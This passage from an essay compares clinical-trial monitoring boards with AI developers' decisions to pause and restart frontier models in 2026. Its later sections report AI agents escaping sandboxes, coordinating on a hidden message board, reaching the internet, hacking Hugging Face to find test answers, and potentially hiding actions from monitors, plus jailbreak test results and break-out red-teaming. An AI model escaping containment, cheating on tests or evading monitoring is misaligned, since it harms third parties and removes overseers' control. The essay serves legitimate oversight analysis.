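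AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from an interim analysis with a cut-off date fixed in advance. Fixing the date prevents a company from choosing the moment when its results look best, but it does not explain why AstraZeneca announced only the older figure when it had newer data. By 25 March AstraZeneca had reported 76%, based on 190 cases (confidence interval 68% to 82%). The trial's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later that year gave 74%.

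These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any of the estimates and hardly changed the case for the vaccine. But the newer data were less favourable. Twice as many volunteers had received the vaccine as the placebo, so the 49 extra cases, taken alone, imply an effectiveness of about 65%.

In remarks reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AstraZeneca used ‘outdated and potentially misleading data’ that overstated the effectiveness*, DeMets, who had served on boards for nearly half a century, called it "very uncommon" for one to challenge a news release. The board itself made no public statement. It could rely on NIAID, which published the concern within hours. In LIGHT, by contrast, the 41% figure stood for about two months before the Cleveland Clinic corrected it.

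### Why interim results stay secret

Chalmers warned in 1967 that doctors who saw an early trend would want the leading drug for their own patients. That danger is greatest while a trial is enrolling. LIGHT had finished enrolling in January 2013, so its main danger was that participants would change treatment or drop out.

The FDA warns that knowing the results can also influence how people run a trial and plan its analysis. It wants boards to be independent partly so that a sponsor can stay blind to the results and still change the trial's design without introducing bias, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

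Interim results also move share prices. Orexigen's shares fell 14% after the halfway results came out, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). Anyone who knew those results beforehand could have made money by selling. A company that chose when to publish interim results could also release the good ones and wait for the bad ones to improve. The published figures would then exaggerate benefits for the same reason that results from trials stopped early do.

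### The claim to know

The argument for openness is that participants bear the risks of a trial and should be able to use what the results so far show about those risks when deciding whether to take the drug. Patients outside the trial may face the same decision, as they did with Contrave, which doctors were prescribing while LIGHT was still running.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that early figures often mislead. A participant told in 2013 that the drug cut cardiovascular risk by 41% would have been worse informed than one told nothing. Participants also join on the understanding that a board will watch the results for them, and the board can have them warned of a danger, as the Women's Health Initiative board did.

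This reply is convincing for early trends, but less so when the board has strong evidence and is still weighing one outcome against another. A participant who fears a stroke more than the board members do might want to leave the trial sooner than the board would recommend.

Boards could also share interim results with the boards of similar trials, which would help protect more participants without making the figures public. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes growing interest in such sharing, although only one of the 13 charters studied expressly allowed it.

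The case for keeping trial results secret is weaker once a company has published a favourable part of them. Keeping the rest of LIGHT's data secret after March 2015 would have left doctors and patients with a number that the board had reason to distrust.

### Who chooses and pays the members

A sponsor normally appoints and pays the board members who will judge its trial. Even if their fee does not depend on what they recommend, members who hope for further appointments may be reluctant to offend the sponsor. Ellenberg describes a more direct conflict in an important trial of Vioxx, a painkiller later withdrawn because it harmed the heart. The board's chairman had substantial financial ties to the drug's manufacturer, and nobody could prove whether these ties had affected his judgement.

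Some critics want an independent public body to choose board members. Ellenberg doubts that a single organisation could find the right experts for every industry trial. She suggests that the FDA could instead check a company's proposed members, as it does for its own advisory committees, and reject those with conflicts. A single ethics committee covering all of a trial's hospitals could also do the checking. Under either scheme the company would still find and pay the members, and FDA checks would require considerably more staff time.

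Companies have asked for looser rules. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, wanted the FDA to allow more flexibility because so few people are qualified to serve. Samsung Bioepis, a Korean drug company, wanted more flexibility about excluding people with strong views on a treatment, because fields such as rare diseases have few experts. It suggested that people could sometimes disclose a conflict instead of being excluded. Disclosure lets outsiders judge a member's advice only if they eventually learn what the advice was.

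Government sponsors have conflicts too, as the NHLBI's pressure on its boards showed. NIAID responded to such concerns by excluding staff with any scientific involvement in a study from that study's interim monitoring.

Independent statistical centres protect the interim results, but they add cost and complexity. Ellenberg describes an alternative in which the trial's own statistician analyses the interim data, and an outsider who has not seen the data takes over only if someone proposes changing the design. PhRMA argued that early, exploratory trials may not need an independent statistician, because the sponsor's team has to see the data throughout. LIGHT had a separate centre, but the centre could not stop the company from leaking results it had properly received for its FDA application.

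### Protection from lawsuits

Members may also worry about being sued over their advice. DeMets wrote in 2013 that they often had no indemnity, which is a sponsor's promise to cover their legal costs and any damages. By then, some NIH institutes had begun to provide cover through contractors.

Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees, so that they would not depend on the sponsor's lawyers. But insurers need to know how often members are sued and what the cases cost, and confidential settlements hide this information.

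Only one of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined mentioned indemnity. The other boards may still have had it, because a sponsor can promise it in each member's contract instead.

### What the charters say about disputes

Charters are hard to study because sponsors rarely publish them. Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters of 18 published Covid-19 trials and received four. They found three more in court records, all from commercial cancer trials, and the rest through a trial registry and journal supplements. Of the 13 charters, eight came from publicly sponsored trials and five from commercial ones. The sample is too small and unusual to show how common any provision is, but it shows what some sponsors and boards have agreed to.

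All 13 charters made the board purely advisory, and 12 included protections against conflicts of interest. They differed more in what data the board could see. Ten gave it unblinded data, but one commercial charter allowed it only blinded data and provided no way to ask for more. In CAST, coded labels may have delayed the board's response to harm, even though that board could break the code.

Few charters explained what would happen after the board made a recommendation. Three required the sponsor or the trial's leaders to respond by a deadline. Only two, both from publicly sponsored trials, dealt with disagreements between the board and the people running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the board to disband if the differences were irreconcilable, but barred its members from publicly announcing either their recommendation or the sponsor's decision, so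 they could not publicly explain why they had left.

Eight charters did not mention any role for the board after the trial, and only one gave it input into the published results. Most of these charters would therefore not cover a dispute like AstraZeneca's. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that boards could help ensure that sponsors report interim findings accurately when a trial stops early.

### Going over the sponsor's head

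In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA expects safety concerns to reach it through the sponsor. It recommends that sponsors report every board recommendation about a product's safety, even when the harm is not serious, and discuss with the agency any recommendation to stop a trial for benefit. If the FDA has important safety information from another trial, it can ask the sponsor to put it in direct contact with the board, King & Spalding explain.

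These arrangements work when the sponsor cooperates. In the charters Eckstein and colleagues studied, two of the five from commercial trials provided for telling regulators what the board recommended. Four charters provided for telling ethics committees, which can stop the research.

If boards could approach regulators freely, sponsors might share less with them, and members might report weak signals early to protect themselves. A narrower rule could let the board contact the regulator only if the sponsor rejected a safety recommendation or published results the board considered misleading. After Orexigen's disclosure, Sharfstein proposed something similar for two-stage trials like LIGHT. The investigators would send the interim results straight to the FDA, and the company would not see them.

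The FDA can also stop approving drugs before their safety trials are complete, a privilege that companies value. Sharfstein and Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force it to do so, according to AJMC. But that would also delay drugs from companies that had kept their results secret.

### A small circle of experts

Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, interviewed 22 board members from nine countries. Most had joined because a colleague or collaborator recommended or invited them, and few had applied or interviewed for the role, which made boards sound closed to outsiders. Some said they had accepted because they respected or had previously worked with the researchers or sponsors who asked them. Conflict-of-interest rules that focus on money may miss such ties.

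Only one of the 22 reported training specifically for the work. Hinga and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 8% of members had received formal training. A statistician who had served since the early 1970s recalled that members used to teach one another, but said there were now too many trials for people to learn that way.

DeMets described a serious shortage of experienced board members in 2013, and PhRMA still described one in 2024. Sponsors make the shortage worse if they invite only people who have served before, because newcomers then cannot get experience. One clinician in the interviews suggested recruiting younger people and retired experts, who have more time. Other interviewees thought sponsors and ethics committees were demanding boards for studies that did not need them. One ethicist had served on a board for a project that only gave information to cancer patients.

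These interviews do not show whether the problems are worse in industry trials, because Hinga and colleagues did not compare types of sponsor. Most of the members they interviewed lived in the United States or Africa, and most of the trials concerned infectious diseases.

### When the money stops

A sponsor can also end a trial for reasons unrelated to its results. CONVINCE compared the blood-pressure drug verapamil with older treatments in about 16,600 people. Its sponsor closed it two years early for commercial reasons, although no board had advised it to. Henry Black and colleagues reported in 2003 that 364 people on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs had had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. These were too few events to establish that the treatments were equivalent.

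Drummond Rennie and Psaty, who later criticised Orexigen, called the decision a broken pact with researchers and patients. Patients had accepted the risks and inconvenience of a trial on the understanding that it would try to answer a medical question. A company could reply that it would start fewer trials if it had to finish every one, and that money spent on a drug with no commercial future cannot pay for research on a better one.

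Stopping a trial for financial reasons does less statistical damage than stopping it because the results look good. If the decision has nothing to do with the data, the estimated effect is less precise but not exaggerated. Outsiders can be confident that the data played no part only if the people who made the decision had not seen the interim results, which is another reason to keep a sponsor blind to them.

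Public funders have ended trials in this way too. In 2025 NIH terminated many research grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. Vishal Patel and colleagues, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, counted 383 clinical trials that lost their grants between late February and mid-August, about one in 30 of the NIH-funded trials they examined. Those 383 trials had enrolled more than 74,000 people. A monitoring board could advise on taking participants off treatment safely, but it had no money to keep a trial open.

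## OpenAI's pauses in 2026, decided by the developer

The sponsor of a large clinical trial usually gets advice from an independent board before deciding whether to continue. OpenAI stopped and restarted work on its most capable AI models several times between July and October 2026. Its own staff gathered most of the evidence, judged it and announced the outcome. A committee of directors had the legal power to block a release, but the public record does not show what role it played in these decisions.

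### Eight weeks from signal to recognition

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. It runs them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. In its incident report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how that separation failed. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, and others found the note and added their own. On 26 May agents used the same service to reach the internet. At about that time an internal team saw some of this activity, but the work continued.

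On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board and to the test of hacking skill that the agents were taking. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

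Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that the attackers were probably its own agents. OpenAI told the public a day later.

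OpenAI therefore recognised the problem 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the service, 23 days after the decision to let the test run, and a week after the attack ended. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the agents' behaviour did not fit its categories of safety or security incident, and recognising such behaviour can require several specialist teams.

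A trial board avoids part of this problem because the same few people see the total number of deaths at each meeting. Even so, late reports and coded labels slowed the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. At OpenAI, nobody seems to have had the job of putting the May, June and July signals together.

Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the main model involved and closely related models. It then found another saved version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety check that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

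### The August pauses and the release of Astra

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, which can also reward cheating that goes unnoticed. After the July attack, OpenAI halted this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said it had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

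OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

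This was the closest OpenAI came to a stopping boundary. It had written the threshold before it tested the model, and it acted when it could not rule out the danger, much as many trial boards act on signs of harm without waiting for proof. But the threshold has no number, so someone has to judge what counts as "many" systems or as well protected. OpenAI can also proceed with a model that crosses the threshold if it judges its own safeguards sufficient.

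OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

The strongest published evidence came from a test modelled on the July attack. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The test was also of the Astra model of that time, while the run restarted on 28 August was for future versions.

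OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on computer defence. Everyone else would get a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI announced the order of the stages but no test for moving from one to the next.

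### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited access to the internet. This time the new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

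On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In mid-November OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It had assigned teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment. The agents succeeded in several ways, and staff fixed the flaws they found and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.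 There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would catch.

OpenAI therefore based the restart on a real test, but it had not announced beforehand what result would be good enough. It told the public in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that assess AI risks, had described a pilot review from earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

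### The questions a charter would answer

The table sets four of OpenAI's decisions against the points that a trial board's charter would settle in advance.

| | Training pause after the July attack | Astra work, 7 August | Training pause, 20 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Agents' past behaviour and the security of research systems | Hacking ability, by tests and expert judgement | An unauthorised internet connection | Persistence and unauthorised behaviour |
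| Trigger set beforehand | None published | Critical threshold, in words | A rule for pausing the affected activity, but none published for the wider pause | A "bar" that OpenAI did not publish |
| Who saw the data | OpenAI, hired advisers and later METR and Redwood | OpenAI, which promised access to government agencies and safety groups | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Evidence for restarting | New security requirements and smaller trial runs | Each activity had to meet the stricter controls | Break-out tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Still held back in November |

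The rule for pausing the affected activity dates from August. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test had continued because of doubt.

The table has no row for who decided because OpenAI's announcements attribute the decisions only to "we". It is also unclear who assessed the most serious risks over the summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing them. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

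### The Safety and Security Committee

Two bodies oversee safety decisions at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors and has more formal power than most trial boards.

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among its members. Altman left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for the reorganisation, one of which kept the committee within the Foundation. The committee can require safety measures, including halting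 a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee can therefore order pauses, but the attorneys general spelled out that power only for releases, and most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were in training and internal testing. The committee could presumably demand safety measures there too, though the published conditions do not expressly mention stopping a training run.

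The committee is also less independent than the FDA would want a monitoring board to be. After the reorganisation its members were Kolter, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of that company.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

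Outsiders can verify very little about the committee. In July OpenAI said its review of the Hugging Face attack was under the committee's oversight (Fortune, 2026). In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. It added that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, but this wording does not specify when either must be involved.

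None of these statements shows whether the committee asked for a pause, approved a restart or saw the evidence before management acted. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever blocked a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Trial boards keep their deliberations secret too, but a sponsor normally has to explain publicly why a trial ended early.

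### The case for deciding internally, and the case against

OpenAI's record after July supports its claim that insiders can act quickly. Staff were examining the September breach within 18 minutes of its start, before an outside board would have been able to meet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company has also built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's engineers know their own systems, and sharing unrepaired flaws with outsiders risks a leak.

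OpenAI reported that stopping came at great cost and delayed its research. It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a good one in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

But Toner also asked whether the public can trust companies to judge risk the way the public would want when a competitor is close behind. Altman seems to have felt this pressure too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Drug companies also face competition, but they cannot shorten a trial without a regulator noticing.

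Employees who see a danger first may also hesitate to report it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In an open letter to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they followed the company's rules at the time and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to set clear rules on working with outside experts and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access. Their letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but unclear rules would discourage reporting whoever is right about the dismissals.

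A panel of scientists set up by the United Nations reviewed the July incident in a brief published on 21 September. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?*. They propose that every AI developer publish who can stop a system, since when, how often that has happened, and whether anyone has tested the stop. OpenAI has given dates and has used its power to stop, but it has not named the people who hold that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that, at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

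Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done in the July attack and why, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report came out two days before the large training run restarted, but approving the restart was not part of their task. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would need much deeper access, including the ability to rerun the models and interview staff, according to The Decoder.

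The argument from speed applies mainly to stopping, where minutes can matter. Restarting took OpenAI 11 days in September and longer for its largest training run in August, long enough for an outside group to have examined at least the main evidence. Expertise is a better reason to keep restarts internal, because few outsiders could judge whether the repairs were adequate. But METR and Redwood were among those who could, and they had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

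## Anthropic's embedded evaluators and outside powers to stop an AI system

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These embedded evaluators would see roughly what employees see. Amodei wanted them to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Sam Altman said OpenAI, which let outside researchers in for days or weeks at a time, would do the same.

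By December 2026, evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish criticism of the company but could not stop it from training or releasing a model.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's staff may discuss other subjects with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

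METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement, explains that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. A trial's monitoring board has much less freedom to speak, because it must keep interim results secret.

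Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

The companies had wanted more control. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say in what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But to judge a model's risks, outsiders may need the information a company most wants to protect.

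METR had criticised Anthropic in public before it had this access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR faulted the sample size, questions and framing of a survey about use of the model that Anthropic had relied on. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report (METR, 2026).

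The review came out in May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report came out roughly two to three months after it, on 20 October and 5 November.

### Who pays, and who dares to talk

Anthropic says an evaluator should be financially independent of the company it assesses. That means, for example, owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, which includes its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It does accept access to models and free use of them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

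METR therefore avoids a conflict of interest found on trial boards, whose members usually take a fee from the sponsor. But Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it, as a sponsor chooses its board, and evaluators who need the company's permission to enter have a reason not to offend it. Smaller groups may also be unable to refuse payment. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that the field needs a workable way to pay for evaluations.

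The evaluation team has too few people, and money does not solve that. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

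Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them, which OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October put in doubt. OpenAI said it dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for such messages. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

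The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because an employee who gives evaluators what they need may also break a rule on confidential information. Anthropic's terms make this less likely by listing what staff may not share and letting them share everything else.

### Anthropic's own rules for pausing

Anthropic still decides whether to pause, and its rules have changed several times. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that if tests showed a model was too risky, Anthropic would not release it until adequate safeguards were in place.

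The company also promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards for the third level, but it had not published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy defined the abilities that would put a model at the fourth level.

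In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the change also means the rule protects the public least when competition is fiercest. A clinical trial's sponsor can also change its stopping rules, but regulators will distrust the change if the sponsor has already seen the results.

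Anthropic has still paused work since then. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training. On 31 August it announced that the outside tests had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

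In the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that it has put new frontier releases on hold until it can detect misuse better.

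Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on its successors. Freedom Bunker describes the wait as already in force, while InfoCom describes it as a planned trial.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, is the closest body to an independent check inside the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. They cannot order a pause themselves, but they could choose directors who would. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

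### Who outside a company can order a halt

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of directors receive the reports. None of the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires a company to publish an auditor's report or lets the auditor stop anything.

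The accord is voluntary. It does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may not see everything its tests find. Its power to remove a model from the European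 market does not clearly extend to a training run in California.

American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek fines for violations but cannot halt a model under the law. Anthropic backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls transparency bills. Some state laws also address outside evaluation.

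Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though neither could have blocked its release. They publicly reported that prompts designed to evade the model's safeguards had got it to answer requests it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

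### Anthropic's proposals for a legal power

Anthropic has called for several versions of a legal power to halt AI models. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators must approve an aircraft before it flies.

Anthropic later shared a narrower draft federal bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

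The FDA can put a drug trial on hold without going to court and without predicting a disaster on this scale. The attack on Hugging Face did not do $1 billion of damage, so the department would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse. However, the bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds to the department within 72 hours, whereas most trial boards do not report directly to a regulator.

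Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as an early attempt to turn the company's ideas into a bill, and said it left out some of what the company wanted. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows what it is asking for, and that the draft's terms were too weak.

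At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators, compulsory testing and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. This time Amodei wanted a power to block training as well as release if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. He also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successors. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

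Critics objected to the proposal for opposite reasons. Congressman Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not said how to restrain officials who had the power to stop an AI system. Le Pogam also argued that large companies would write the rules to shut out smaller ones.

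### Should evaluators be able to stop a model?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the comparison leaves out the independence and powers that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding payment, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

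They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. An evaluator with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt a short, published list of actions:

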